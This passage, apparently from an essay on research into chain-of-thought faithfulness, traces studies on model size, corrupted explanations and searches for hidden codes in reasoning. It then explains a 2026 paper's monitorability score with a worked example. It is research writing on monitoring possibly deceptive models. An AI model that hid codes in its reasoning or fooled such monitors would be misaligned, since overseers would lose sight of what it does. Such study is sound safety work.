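Concern about future systems also gives researchers a reason to study model size. In 2022, Lanham suggested building models with fewer layers, which would limit how much they could work out internally and might make them rely more on what they write. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues compared models of different sizes and concluded that faithful reasoning might require a less capable model than the best one available. DeYoung and colleagues had instead compared different explanations of the same model, which is more useful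 to someone who already has a model and wants to explain it.

Purpose can't be the whole explanation, because Rajani and colleagues ran what amounts to a corruption test, and Yu and colleagues looked for hidden codes, though neither group was concerned about deceptive AI. In these systems, as in chain-of-thought prompting, the explanation comes before the answer and the model can use it, so researchers can corrupt the explanation or look for a code in it. Concern about oversight gave researchers a reason to apply such tests systematically to general-purpose models.

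It also changed what counts as success. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) takes its definition of faithfulness from Jacovi and Goldberg but measures it with Mayne and colleagues' simulatability score. It measures monitorability separately, with a score that combines two rates:

g-mean² = share of problem cases the monitor catches × share of harmless cases it clears

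A monitor that catches 80% of problem cases and clears 90% of harmless ones scores 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0 because it clears no harmless cases. A high score is valuable in itself to an overseer, but under the 2020 guidelines neither measure would establish faithfulness.
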